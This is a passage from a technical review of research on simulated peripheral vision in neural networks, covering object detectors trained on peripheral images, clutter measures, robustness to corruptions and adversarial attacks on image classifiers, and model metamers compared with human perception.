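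Part of the gap arose because the images were unfamiliar, since training closed some of it. More training might close more, especially with several scrambled versions of each photograph. The team also lacked the resources to train the DINO detectors, which did best without peripheral training, so the gap that remained after training one older design is weak evidence of how well detectors in general could do.

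The form of the task may also affect the results. People can compare the two images directly, but a detector is trained to draw tight boxes around objects and name them, and its answer here comes from a scoring rule it wasn't designed for. A fairer test would train a small decoder on the detector's internal activity to identify which image contains the object, as Doerig and colleagues did for verniers. If the decoder matched human accuracy, the detector would already have the information and the scoring rule would be at fault. Until someone tries this, the results show that these detectors use peripheral images poorly, but not where in the network the information is lost. Vasha DuTell, a member of the team, told MIT News that trained detectors improve a little but "are not quite like humans".

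### Clutter and object size

People's critical eccentricity was higher for large objects than for small ones, and lower in photographs with many labelled objects. The detectors showed neither pattern. Even those trained on COCO-Periph had low critical eccentricities at every size and every level of clutter.

The detectors did badly in uncluttered scenes as well as cluttered ones, so the flat line on the graph of their accuracy against clutter doesn't show robustness. Their critical eccentricities also had little room to fall, so a real effect of clutter could be hard to see. With only 24 photographs, other differences between the scenes could easily hide or imitate such an effect.

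The measure of clutter was also crude. Harrington and colleagues counted the labelled objects in the whole photograph, but COCO's labels miss many objects, and ten books on a distant shelf raise the count without crowding a cup in the foreground. People's performance still varied with this count, so it must capture something relevant, but a measure of clutter around the target would be more likely to reveal any effect on the detectors.

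Researchers can test robustness to clutter by showing a network the same object in an ordinary photograph with and without neighbours, and checking that accuracy falls only slightly. A test of human likeness compares the network with people, and the network should lose accuracy at the same spacings and make the same mistakes. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* sets a strict standard for human likeness, arguing that researchers should reject any model that does not produce both crowding and uncrowding.

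Training on COCO-Periph has not been shown to achieve either aim. On ordinary photographs, many of them cluttered, AP fell from 36.7 to 33.8 with new training and to 36.1 with fine-tuning. These averages combine cluttered and sparse scenes, so training could still help in the most crowded photographs. The flanker experiments do not test this, because none of them used networks trained on texture-like images. A direct test would train texture and reference networks from the same starting filters, then test both on untransformed objects with neighbours at several distances.

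### Measuring clutter from a point of gaze

Such experiments need a measure of clutter that depends on where the observer is looking. Deza and Eckstein (2016), in *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?*, adapted an existing measure, Feature Congestion, for this purpose. The original measure uses colour, contrast and orientation to map clutter across an image, then averages the map into a single score, which is the same wherever the observer looks.

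Their foveated version multiplies that score by a measure of how much pooling would alter the map near the target:

$$\mathrm{FFC}=\mathrm{FC}\times\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left|M_{\text{pooled}}(p)-M(p)\right|$$

FC is the ordinary score, *M* is the clutter map, and *p* runs over the *P* positions in a window 6° across, centred on the target. The program makes the pooled map by replacing every value in a pooling region with the highest value in that region. If a region contains the values 2, 4, 9 and 5, all four become 9. The differences are 7, 5, 0 and 4, which average 4, so an ordinary score of 3 would become 3 × 4 = 12. There is no pooling at the point of gaze, so the foveated score there is 0.

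Deza and Eckstein asked 13 people to find a person in short aerial clips while looking 1°, 4°, 9° or 15° away from the target's location. When the clips lasted a tenth of a second, the share of targets that people detected had a correlation of −0.19 with the ordinary clutter score and −0.82 with the foveated score. For three other clutter measures, the correlations were between −0.19 and −0.30 for the ordinary versions and between −0.74 and −0.77 for the foveated versions.

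Most of this improvement could come from eccentricity alone. The ordinary score gives a scene the same value at all four eccentricities, so it cannot predict that people miss more targets further out. Almost any score that rises with eccentricity would predict this. The researchers do not report how well eccentricity alone predicts detection.

The formula also gives a foveated score of 0 whenever the area around the target is equally cluttered everywhere, however dense the clutter is. The highest value in each region then equals all the others, so pooling changes nothing. Real scenes are rarely so even, but a page of closely printed text might come close.

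The foveated measure takes only 0.7 seconds per image, so it would be easy to apply to the photographs that Harrington and colleagues used. Comparing scenes at one eccentricity at a time would show whether the measure predicts which objects people and detectors miss, because eccentricity alone could not then produce the correlation.

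## Testing changed scenes, corruptions and adversarial attacks

Blur, noise, distortion and deliberate tampering can alter an image's pixels while leaving every object in place and in view. Networks trained on simulated peripheral vision are more robust than ordinary networks to some of these changes, mostly those that resemble the transform's effect on their training images.

### Swapping the inputs

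In the June 2020 version of their study, Deza and Konkle tested foveated texture networks on images prepared for standard networks, and vice versa. The foveated networks lost 1.78 percentage points of accuracy on undistorted scenes, while the standard networks lost 5.30 points on foveated scenes.

If both kinds of network start from the same accuracy, the foveated networks lose an average of 0.9 points across the two kinds of image and the standard networks lose 2.7, so the foveated networks lead by less than two points overall. Part of this lead may have little to do with texture. Undistorted scenes are easier to classify, and the foveated networks were trained on images with sharp detail at the centre, whereas the standard networks had no training on distorted images. Many other distortions would probably produce the same asymmetry.

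With augmentation, the losses were 1.40 and 9.92 points. This wider gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of network had different augmentation.

A team could train a network on transformed images and then use it on ordinary photographs without the slow transform. Based on these figures, the network would lose less than two points.

The 2021 version added the blur networks. Texture networks and reference networks performed similarly across the four kinds of image. The uniform-blur networks were the best at classifying images prepared for other networks when they used AlexNet, but did worse with ResNet18. The foveated-blur networks did well with both designs. Deza and Konkle suggest that ResNet18's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may be a disadvantage, or that the network may have overfitted (learned details specific to its training images).

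Blur training could help in this test because it makes a network depend on broad shapes and areas of colour, which largely survive in all four kinds of image. However, the blur networks were less accurate than the texture networks on their own kind of image, so a small drop on unfamiliar images does not necessarily make them the better choice. The 2021 results show that a network can perform well on another network's images without texture training.

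### Fine detail and coarse shapes

Deza and Konkle also removed either the fine or the coarse content of the test scenes. To keep only coarse content, they applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 40 pixels. To keep only fine content, they subtracted a blurred copy from the image and added back the average colour *m*:

$$H=I-G_\sigma * I+m$$

Here *G* is the Gaussian blur and *σ* is its standard deviation. A weak blur changes only the finest edges, so subtracting a weakly blurred copy from the image leaves little besides those edges. The smallest *σ* used for these images was 0.4 pixels.

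The texture and reference networks classified scenes better from fine detail, and both kinds of blur network classified them better from coarse content. The result for the foveated-blur networks is surprising because their training images were sharp at the centre. Their first layer learned some filters for fine detail, so the later layers presumably made little use of them. The first-layer filters of the texture networks looked much like those of the reference networks, despite the scrambled periphery of the texture networks' training images.

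There is only weak evidence that texture training makes a network rely more on fine detail than ordinary training does. In the 2021 version, texture networks did better than reference networks on fine detail for only some network designs. In the 2020 version, foveated and standard networks differed significantly on blurred scenes but not on scenes reduced to fine detail.

The test with blurred scenes also favours the blur networks, because Deza and Konkle added the extra blur to each network's usual input. Two Gaussian blurs with standard deviations *β* and *σ* combine into one with a standard deviation of

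$$\sqrt{\beta^2+\sigma^2}$$

The uniform-blur images already had a blur of 3.47 pixels. Adding 3 pixels of blur raises this to only 4.6, while the reference images go from 0 to 3. Adding 10 pixels brings the totals to 10.6 and 10, so the initial difference matters mainly for mild blur. Testing every network on identical blurred images would remove this difference.

### Corruptions of photographs

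Corruptions are changes such as noise, blur and altered brightness that can degrade an ordinary photograph. Harrington and colleagues tested their detectors on COCO-C, which applies 15 corruptions to COCO photographs at five strengths. The detectors had not trained on any of these corruptions. The table gives the detectors' average precision.

| Faster-RCNN | Original photographs | All corruptions | Mildest | Strongest | Brightness | Elastic distortion |
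|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 36.7 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 9.6 | 28.3 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 9.8 | 27.3 | 14.5 |
| Newly trained on COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 25.3 | 15.0 |

Harrington and colleagues write that the newly trained detector scored slightly higher than the pretrained one, averaged over all corruptions, but in this table it scored 0.6 points lower. Only the fine-tuned detector scored higher than the pretrained one, by a little over 0.1 points. With one training run for each detector, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

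The sentence would be true if it referred to the share of its original score that each detector kept, which was 47% for the pretrained detector, 48% for the fine-tuned one and 49% for the newly trained one. Harrington and colleagues do not say that they meant this share. The score itself matters more when choosing a detector, because a detector that loses less can still find fewer objects if it started lower.

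The clearest gain was for elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small areas of an image. The new training raised the detector's score from 11.9 to 15.0, or by about a quarter, although the detector did worse on undamaged photographs. Harrington and colleagues also found a gain for glass blur. They class both distortions as geometric changes.

They found that peripheral training slightly lowered performance on images with noise or changed contrast. The largest loss came with changed brightness, where the newly trained detector scored 3.0 points lower than the detector without this training. But it also scored 2.9 points lower on the original photographs. Changing the brightness lowered both detectors' scores by roughly 8.5 points, so the 3.0-point loss is little evidence that the training made the detector much more sensitive to brightness.

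These results make sense because TTM moves strokes but is meant to preserve contrast and texture. Training on its output exposes a detector to many objects with bent or displaced outlines, but few with changed contrast or graininess. Harrington and colleagues also point out that the transform resembles geometric corruptions more than noise.

The experiment did not include a detector trained on photographs with simple random warping, which takes far less computing than TTM. If warping produced the same gain on elastic distortion, that gain would not require texture statistics.

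### How an adversarial attack works

An adversarial attack alters an image to make the network give a wrong answer, using a change that people barely notice, if at all. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows every filter in the network and can calculate how each pixel affects the network's error.

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the original image, it repeats the step

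$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left[x_t+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)\right]$$

where *L* is the network's error on the correct answer and the gradient ∇ gives the effect of each pixel on *L*. The sign tells the attacker whether to brighten or darken a pixel, *λ* is the size of the step, and "clip" keeps every pixel within *ε* of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an *ε* of 0.008 allows a change of about two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. Some attacks limit the total change across the image instead of the change to each pixel.

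The texture transform makes much larger changes than adversarial attacks do. Deza and Konkle's texture images had a mean squared error of 977, or a typical difference of about 31 per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Small adversarial changes do damage because the attacker matches them to the network's weaknesses. A network that copes with a large random scramble may therefore still fail when the change is small and deliberate.

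### When a failed attack proves little

A defence can appear to work because it misleads the attacker's calculation, even though harmful changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network processes the image. A pixel at 0.44 becomes 0.4, and so does one at 0.441. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. Yet raising the pixel to 0.46 would make it 0.5 after rounding, which might change the network's prediction. Choosing a crop or discarding part of an image can cause the same problem, because a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't affect which part is kept. Attackers can avoid this problem by replacing such a step with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient.

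A defence that adds fresh noise every time the network runs causes a different problem, because a gradient calculated with one sample of noise may be a poor guide to the gradient with the next. The attacker can average gradients over many samples, a method called expectation over transformation. Researchers can also fix the noise during the test, so that the attacker faces the same system at every step.

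Researchers can also compute an attack without accounting for the defence. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) make this criticism of a 2015 foveation defence, which cropped each image only after the attack had finished. Its reported robustness may therefore be too high.

These problems matter for simulated peripheral vision because many of the transforms add noise, choose a point of gaze or discard samples. To show convincingly that a model resists adversarial attacks, researchers need to attack through the complete system, increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and include some attacks that do not use gradients.

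### Texture and adversarial robustness

Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) tested texture most directly in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*. They put the foveated texture transform into VGG-11, a convolutional network, and trained ten copies from different random starts to recognize either 20 scene categories from Places or 20 object categories from EcoSet, a collection of photographs sorted by everyday nouns. They then attacked the networks with PGD at several stages of training.

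The texture transform significantly improved robustness for scenes, especially at the point in training when validation error was lowest, but gave no statistically significant improvement for objects. These results don't establish that texture helps more with scenes than with objects, because the difference between the two gains would have to be tested directly. Such a difference is plausible because texture statistics suit scenes with distinctive materials.

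Gant and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They also disturbed the network's features in directions that do not correspond to texture, which is a useful control because almost any disturbance might interfere with an attack.

The transform's calculations are mostly smooth, so an attacker can compute gradients through them, but it also mixes random noise into the features. The gain for scenes is convincing only if the attack fixed that noise or averaged over many samples of it. The study's abstract mentions no check for gradient obfuscation. Harrington and colleagues did not test their COCO-Periph detectors against adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether TTM improves adversarial robustness.

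### Sampling the image like a retina

Researchers have tested other kinds of foveation more thoroughly. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tried two designs based on ResNet. One resamples the image densely near the point of gaze and sparsely further out. The other takes four square crops around the point of gaze, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40 pixels, and processes each in a separate branch of the network. Both designs average their answers over five points of gaze.

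Averaging several views might help by itself, so Reddy and colleagues compared these designs with an ordinary ResNet and a ResNet that averaged its predictions over different regions of the image. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, retinal sampling was the most accurate at 62.9%, followed by the averaging baseline at 61.3%, the ordinary ResNet at 59.5% and the network with four crops at 56.3%.

Under attacks with *ε* up to 0.02, the two foveated designs improved on the best baseline by about 0% to 30%, depending on the attack and the dataset. They made little difference under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, both did worse than a network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

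Most of these experiments used only ten ImageNet categories, which the researchers chose because they look distinct. A small change to an image is less likely to make a network mistake a panda for a snake than for another kind of bear, so the gains may be smaller when a network has to choose among 1,000 categories.

To guard against gradient obfuscation, Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole system and used five fixed points of gaze during the test, so random gaze could not mislead the attack. The improvement stayed about the same when they increased the attack from 5 to 20 steps. It was also larger against PGD than against a weaker one-step attack, which makes it unlikely that the foveated networks did well only because the attacks were weak. They report that neither design suffers from gradient obfuscation.

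### Blurring the periphery and adding noise

Shah and colleagues developed a transform called R-Blur. It adds random noise to the image, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy and blurs both increasingly with distance from the point of gaze. It then blends the copies so that the periphery is blurrier and less colourful than the centre. During training, the point of gaze was random. During testing, a second network predicted where a person would look, and Shah and colleagues averaged the trained network's predictions from five such points.

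They compared R-Blur with several other networks, all with the same ordinary augmentation. Their attack was a refined version of PGD with 25 steps. The ImageNet results were:

| Network | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet averaged over five shifted and rotated copies | 68.3% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| Retinal sampling, from Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
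| Filters modelled on V1 | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

In this comparison, retinal sampling was barely more robust than averaging over rotated copies, a method unrelated to foveation. Reddy and colleagues found a larger advantage over their own averaging baseline, but mostly with far fewer categories, so their result may not carry over to harder tasks.

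R-Blur's robustness also declined quickly as attacks became stronger. On ImageNet, it classified 35% of images correctly when *ε* was 0.002, 18% at 0.004 and 2% at 0.008. Adversarial training was much better against attacks and slightly better on unaltered images. R-Blur's main advantage was on common corruptions, such as fog, noise and compression. At the strongest of five corruption levels, it classified 23% of images correctly, compared with 13% for the ordinary ResNet and 18% for adversarial training. At the mildest level, the ordinary ResNet did slightly better than R-Blur.

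R-Blur's results cannot count simply as evidence for foveation, because the transform combines several changes. Shah and colleagues separated them on ten EcoSet categories, with *ε* at 0.008:

| Version | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| R-Blur with one point of gaze | 88% | 34% |
| R-Blur without blur | 87% | 17% |
| R-Blur without noise | 90% | 11% |
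| Noise and uniform blur | 85% | 36% |
| Noise alone | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur alone | 88% | 5% |

Removing the noise reduced accuracy the most. Training with noise alone gave 30% accuracy, and adding the same blur everywhere raised this to 36%. Full R-Blur scored higher than that only when it used several points of gaze rather than one. So most of the robustness in this test came from the noise, and the extra benefit of foveation seems to depend on averaging several views.

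The individual figures need some caution because R-Blur without blur, which still contains noise, scored 13 points lower than noise alone. The parts may interact unexpectedly, or results may vary considerably between training runs. Training each version from several random starts would show which.

On the full ImageNet task, noise alone scored 34% against the weakest attack, almost as high as R-Blur's 35%. At an *ε* of 0.004, noise alone fell to 10% and R-Blur to 18%. The other parts of the transform made a clearer difference at this attack strength, but the comparison does not separate the effect of foveation from that of averaging over several views.

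### Testing the robustness of R-Blur

Shah and colleagues describe their checks in more detail than the other studies discussed here. They used the same sample of noise for every test image, so the attacker faced a fixed target. They ran the attack for up to 100 steps and found that 25 steps were almost as effective as 50, and that accuracy stopped falling after 50. Averaging gradients over ten samples made no difference. A group of four attacks, one of which does not need gradients, lowered accuracy by at most another 3 points.

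They also tried calculating the gradient as though R-Blur returned the image unchanged. This would have strengthened the attack if R-Blur's own gradients had been misleading. It weakened the attack instead, raising accuracy from about 18% to 52%.

A separate method gave a statistical guarantee of robustness. It runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and uses the answers to calculate a distance within which, with at least 99.9% confidence, no change to the image can alter the majority answer. The method does not use gradients, so gradient obfuscation cannot inflate the result. For 200 images from each dataset, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not a single run of the network.

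This method also gave some evidence that R-Blur does more than training with noise. A network trained only with noise did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise was as strong as the training noise, but when it was twice as strong, R-Blur was more than 10 points ahead on ImageNet at the largest distances.

The researchers may have given R-Blur an advantage by choosing the gaze points from the original images and keeping them during the attack. In practice, a system would have only the attacked image and might choose the wrong points. This probably made little difference, since five predetermined points worked about as well as the predicted ones in the test with ten categories.

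### Foveation inside a transformer

In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) built foveation into the network itself. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. Their Foveated Dynamic Transformer gives every token information at three scales, from its own patch and from progressively larger neighbourhoods. In each block of the network, a small layer selects which tokens to process. The others pass to the next block unchanged.

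With a target of processing half the tokens, the new network reached 81.9% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories, compared with 80.9% for the baseline, a standard vision transformer called DeiT. It also needed about 35% fewer multiplications and additions. Akkaya and colleagues report average gains over DeiT of 27% under adversarial attack, 3% with natural corruptions and 6% in tests of shortcut learning (reliance on clues that happen to accompany a category). The adversarial tests covered 12 kinds of attack, and the network had not trained on attacked images.

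These gains do not show that a human-like periphery helps. Every token receives the same three scales wherever it is in the image, so nothing becomes coarser with eccentricity. The network also has convolutional layers that DeiT lacks. Testing a version with these layers but no token selection, and another with random selection, would help separate the possible causes.

The selection step also makes the adversarial result harder to judge. It compares two numbers and then either processes the token or skips it. An attacker can therefore use ordinary gradients to find out how to change the content of selected tokens, but not how to change which tokens are selected. During training, Akkaya and colleagues use a smooth approximation of this step so that the network can learn what to select. An attacker could use the same approximation, and the 27% figure is good evidence of robustness only if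 it holds against such an attack.

*SAFER-AiD* (2025) describes a design that samples an image sharply at some places and coarsely elsewhere, then selects further places to sample. A reconstruction model fills in the rest before the image goes to an ordinary classifier. A fair attack has to include the selection of places and the reconstruction as well as the classifier.

### Which changes resemble the transform

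The results fit together better when each change is compared with what the network saw in training.

| Change in the test image | Texture transform | Blur | R-Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts and distortions of shape | Similar | Different | Different |
| Loss of fine detail | Different | Similar | Similar in the periphery |
| Random noise | Different | Different | Similar |
| Altered brightness or contrast | Different | Blur lowers the contrast of fine detail only | As for blur, with paler colours |
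| Adversarial change | Different | Different | Different: the noise is much larger and not aimed at the network |

The gain on elastic distortion after COCO-Periph training fits this pattern, as do the blur networks' accuracy on blurred scenes and R-Blur's robustness to noise. The only noise in R-Blur's training was Gaussian, but the network was also robust to other kinds, so the benefit can extend somewhat beyond the exact corruption used in training.

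The texture transform does not resemble an adversarial attack, yet Gant and colleagues found that it improved adversarial robustness for scenes. They kept the transform in place during testing, so it may have weakened the attacker's changes before they reached the rest of the network, in addition to any effect on what the network learned. Attacking the trained network with the transform removed would separate these explanations, provided that the network still classifies unaltered images well without it.

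## Comparing networks with human peripheral vision through metamers

A network can resist an attack or recognise a half-hidden scene without processing images as peripheral vision does. Metamers allow a more direct comparison. A researcher makes an image that a network cannot distinguish from a photograph, then checks whether people can. If people see the difference even far from the point of gaze, the network has discarded information that human peripheral vision keeps.

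### Making a network's metamer

The search works as it does for a mongrel, with the network's responses in place of texture statistics. Let *x* be the photograph and *g*(*x*) the list of all the responses, or activations, at one layer of the network. The program starts with random noise and changes its pixels to find the image *x*′ that minimises the distance between the two lists:

$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\frac{\lVert g(z)-g(x)\rVert}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

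*z* stands for any image the program might try, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If the photograph gives activations of 3 and 4 and the current image gives 3 and 3.5, the distance is 0.5. Dividing by √(3² + 4²) = 5, computed from the photograph's activations, gives a loss of 0.1. The network's filters stay fixed throughout.

Different images can produce the same activations because each layer combines values. For example, a unit that adds two neighbouring pixels gives the same response to 0.2 and 0.8 as to 0.5 and 0.5. Later layers cannot recover the difference, so in a feedforward network an image that matches the photograph at one layer also matches it at every later layer. Metamers from early layers usually look much like the photograph, since the network has discarded little information by then, while those from late layers can look very different.

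In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this search for 24,000 steps per image. They had to adjust the gradient calculation because many networks replace negative sums with zero, where the gradient is also zero. Random noise leaves many units in this state, which gives the search no direction, so they treated the gradient of this operation as 1 everywhere at the matched layer.

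They also counted a metamer as successful only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired photographs matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. Without such checks, a failed search could look like a peculiarity of the network.

### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, found that people could recognise metamers from early layers of a network but not those from deeper layers. The 2023 study tested many more networks. Participants saw an image at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

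Human accuracy at recognizing the metamers fell to near chance at the last layers of all ten networks with standard training. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as well as they did the photographs. Networks that learned without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture had the same problem.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each metamer instead of testing whether they could see any difference from the original. A network trained only to name objects need not keep every visible detail, so people could easily tell its metamers from photographs even if it recognised objects exactly as they do.

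Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise. Random changes of the same size during training did not have this effect. With adversarial training, people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs.

Robustness itself does not seem to cause the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness to attacks was not significantly correlated with the recognisability of the metamers (correlation 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. That version smooths its maps before shrinking them, while the other begins with noisy filters modelled on V1. Robustness to common corruptions did not predict recognisability either (correlation −0.16). A good score on the robustness tests in the previous section is therefore little evidence that a network discards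 the same information as people.

Other networks also failed to recognise many of these metamers, and they tended to fail on the same ones that people did. This suggests that each network ignores some differences for reasons specific to that network, and that neither the task nor human vision requires it to ignore them. Adversarial training appears to make networks ignore fewer of these differences.

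Passing the test proves little by itself. A program that returned every image unchanged would pass, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph.

### Moving the metamers into the periphery

These participants looked straight at the metamers, but in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) showed people similar images away from the point of gaze. The metamers of an adversarially trained network keep an object's rough layout but distort its details locally, somewhat as texture models do. Harrington and Deza wondered whether such networks are robust because they represent objects the way peripheral vision does.

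Harrington and Deza compared three kinds of synthetic image. Two came from ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. Both networks had learned to sort photographs into nine kinds of animal. For about 100 photographs of each kind, Harrington and Deza adjusted two different samples of noise to match the photograph's activations in each network's second-to-last layer.

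The third kind was the texform, a texture-synthesised image of an object that keeps its coarse shape and local textures but is usually unrecognisable. Bria Long, Chen-Ping Yu and Talia Konkle used texforms in 2018 to study the middle stages of vision. A program makes a texform by running the Freeman-Simoncelli model with the simulated point of gaze outside the picture, so the whole object lies in the simulated periphery.

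Harrington and Deza deliberately kept each texform the same wherever it appeared on the screen, rather than using metamers designed for particular eccentricities. If the distortion had grown with eccentricity, accuracy might have stayed near chance everywhere, leaving no curve to compare with the network's.

Twelve students each spent six hours on two tasks. The images were 6.67° wide and appeared for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to look directly at those in the periphery.

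In the odd-one-out task, students saw three images in their peripheral vision, one after another with half-second gaps, and picked the one that differed. Chance accuracy was 33%. In the matching task, they saw one image at the centre of gaze, then a one-second mask, then two candidates, one on the left and one on the right. They chose the candidate that matched the first image, with a chance accuracy of 50%. The odd-one-out task always came first so that nobody had already seen the images in central vision.

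In some trials the students had to tell an original from a synthetic image, and in others they compared two synthetic images made from different noise. Both tasks gave the same pattern:

| Source of the synthetic images | Original against synthetic | Synthetic against synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Almost perfect at every eccentricity | Near chance at every eccentricity |
| Adversarially trained network | Falls with eccentricity, nearing chance slightly above 30° | Falls with eccentricity |
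| Texforms | Falls in a similar way | Falls in a similar way |

The curves for texforms and the adversarially trained network nearly overlapped, and individual students showed the same trends. Harrington and Deza reasoned that if texforms capture some of what peripheral vision does, the adversarially trained network does too.

The networks also classified the texforms. The adversarially trained network was correct almost twice as often as the standard network, so it makes better use of the information that texforms preserve.

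### What the matching curves show

People could tell the standard network's metamers from photographs even in the far periphery, so the network discards information that people still have there. The flat lines for accuracy across eccentricities add nothing to this result. The metamers barely resemble the original photographs, so telling them apart is trivial at any eccentricity. Two metamers are hard to tell apart anywhere because both look like noise, so accuracy in that comparison started near chance and had little room to fall.

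The similarity between the other two curves partly results from the design. Before the experiment, Harrington and Deza tried several scaling factors and simulated points of gaze for the texforms. They chose the combination whose average DISTS distance from the originals was closest to that of the adversarially trained network's images, which had a scaling factor of 0.5. This made the comparison fair by giving both kinds of image about the same amount of visible distortion, but it also made similar accuracy more likely. Their later finding that the two kinds had similar DISTS scores is not independent evidence, because they had selected the texforms for that similarity.

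DISTS does not account for eccentricity, so the matching did not guarantee that both curves would fall at the same rate. But almost any moderate distortion becomes harder to see further from the point of gaze. Mild blur, faint noise or slight warping might produce much the same curve if it started from the same accuracy near the centre. Because the experiment included no such distortion, the shared decline is weak evidence for texture-like processing in particular.

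Two altered images can also be equally hard to distinguish from the original photograph for different reasons. Suppose one version of a turtle photograph has a scrambled shell pattern and another has a misplaced foot. If people notice each change 60% of the time at 20°, the curves agree at that point, even though the versions have lost different information.

A more direct test would show people an adversarially trained network's metamer and a texform of the same photograph. If both models discard only what peripheral vision loses at 30°, people viewing the images at 30° should be unable to tell them apart or to tell either one from the original. In Harrington and Deza's experiment, the two synthetic images in a trial always came from the same model.

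The texforms had a smaller problem. For 18 of the 894 photographs, the program produced identical images from both samples of noise, which would have made it impossible to compare two synthetic images. Harrington and Deza discovered this after the experiment and left out those photographs, which were only 2% of the set and so probably made little difference.

Harrington and Deza also argue that the adversarially trained network may describe peripheral vision better than texforms do, because its images have a higher mean squared error at a similar DISTS score. They infer that the network discards more detail that people do not need. But moving a stroke can raise mean squared error as much as removing one, so a higher error does not necessarily mean that more detail was discarded. The argument also assumes that DISTS measures what people see in the periphery, which it was not designed to do.

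The study used one network of each kind, so it cannot show that robustness produces human-like peripheral processing. Feather and colleagues' results with 25 adversarially trained networks are a reason to doubt this link, although their participants used central vision. Repeating the peripheral experiment with several equally robust networks would show how much the result depends on the particular network.

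Harrington and Deza suggest that peripheral vision might help make human vision robust. As people look around, they see the same object both sharply and in the texture-like form of the periphery, and must learn to recognise it in both. Earlier work had found that ordinary training on images synthesised from a robust network also makes a new network robust, so training on peripheral images might do the same. Thomas Wallis, who led the scene metamer experiments described earlier, called this an "intriguing hypothesis" worth further investigation in the MIT News article *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines*. The hypothesis has only partial support, because the foveated texture transform significantly improved adversarial robustness for scenes but not for objects.

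### Changing a photograph until people notice

A metamer test finds image changes that people notice but that barely affect a network's activations. Researchers can also look for the opposite, changes that alter the activations but that people miss. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAME* with an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

They started from a photograph instead of noise. For three layers of the network, they computed Gram matrices, the tables of correlations that also define textures in GramStatTexNet. They then used a statistical method to find the main ways these correlations vary across 1,000 photographs. During the experiment, their program could generate images by increasing or decreasing one of these patterns, and it was designed to keep the others fixed.

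Eight people saw a photograph and an altered version of it in turn, then saw one of the two images again and said which it was. The images were 4° wide and appeared 4°, 8° or 12° from the point of gaze, while an eye tracker checked where people looked. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. Kamao and colleagues used the answers to estimate the threshold, the size of change at which people are right 70.7% of the time.

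The units differ between layers, so the table shows each threshold relative to its value at 4°.

| Layer of the network | 4° | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Last before the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Changes to the statistics of the first and middle layers had to be 40% larger at 12° than at 4° before people noticed them. For the last layer, the increase was small, and no two eccentricities differed significantly.

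This fits Harrington and Deza's result. They kept the late activations of a similar network fixed, and people noticed the remaining differences less often further into the periphery. When Kamao and colleagues changed late-layer statistics, people continued to notice the changes there. Both results would follow if peripheral vision kept much of the information that the late layers of these networks represent. The evidence is thin, because the second experiment stopped at 12° and covered only three patterns of variation in each layer.

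Kamao and colleagues also conclude that the network's first layer is the least human-like, since its statistics could change the most before people noticed. Four measures of image difference, including SSIM and DISTS, supported this ranking. However, every image appeared at least 4° from the point of gaze. The network's first filters are only 7 pixels wide and respond mainly to fine detail, so people's limited peripheral acuity may explain part of the result. Repeating the measurements at the centre of gaze would help separate the two explanations.

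### Textures in networks and in people

Two further studies from 2026 compared how networks and people group textures. Their results matter for simulated peripheral vision because the foveated texture transform uses VGG-19 features to represent texture.

De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used 5,640 photographs of textures that people had labelled with 47 words, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". They computed Gram matrices from 12 convolutional networks and clustered the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of these matrices. They measured how much a photograph's group revealed about its label. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information, and the best network gave about 2.7.

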